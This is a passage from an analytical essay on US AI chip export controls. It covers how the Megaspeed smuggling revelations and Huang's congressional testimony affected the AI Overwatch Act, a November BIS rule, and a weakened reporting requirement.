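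The personal scandal is harder to separate from the enforcement gap. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information. These allegations would have made headlines even if Megaspeed had accounted for every chip. Warren tried to separate the two issues by saying that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with", but a hearing about inventory records alone would have attracted much less attention.

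The House majority for the AI Overwatch Act predated both the Megaspeed revelations and Huang's testimony. The House added the act to its version of the defence bill in July and passed the bill on the 22nd of that month (Senate Armed Services Committee). Most of the final text must also have been drafted before Huang's hearing, since negotiators released it five days later. The scandal probably mattered most by making it politically harder to remove measures that already had support. Gallego, a Democrat, reminded Huang that new leadership would soon have "a lot more subpoena power" (Decoding Fox News).

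BIS must have been working on its November rule before the New York Times published its story on Megaspeed. The agency issued the rule on 16 November, six days after the story, and a rule that long takes much more than six days to write. Much of it also covers activities that had been legal, such as renting chips to Chinese companies. According to McGuire, another legal gap remains open, because companies can still sell AI chips without a licence to Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Better telemetry would not stop these sales, because they are legal.

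Judging from this record, exposed smuggling has done more to strengthen support for the controls in Congress than to weaken it. It mainly helped members who already wanted tighter rules overcome opposition that had defeated them a year earlier. Opposition to the remedies has remained powerful, especially in the executive branch, where it helped end the AI Diffusion Rule. There is little evidence that smuggling itself persuaded anyone to relax the controls.

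It is also easier to win support for a bill than for its specific requirements. Between the unanimous committee vote in March and the June amendment, the duty to report failed checks became optional. The industry would have welcomed that change, though nobody has published evidence that lobbying caused it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days, with support from both parties. If the final text keeps the June wording, Commerce will decide during 2027 whether companies have to report anything, when attention from the hearings may have faded but the chipmakers' lawyers will still be involved.
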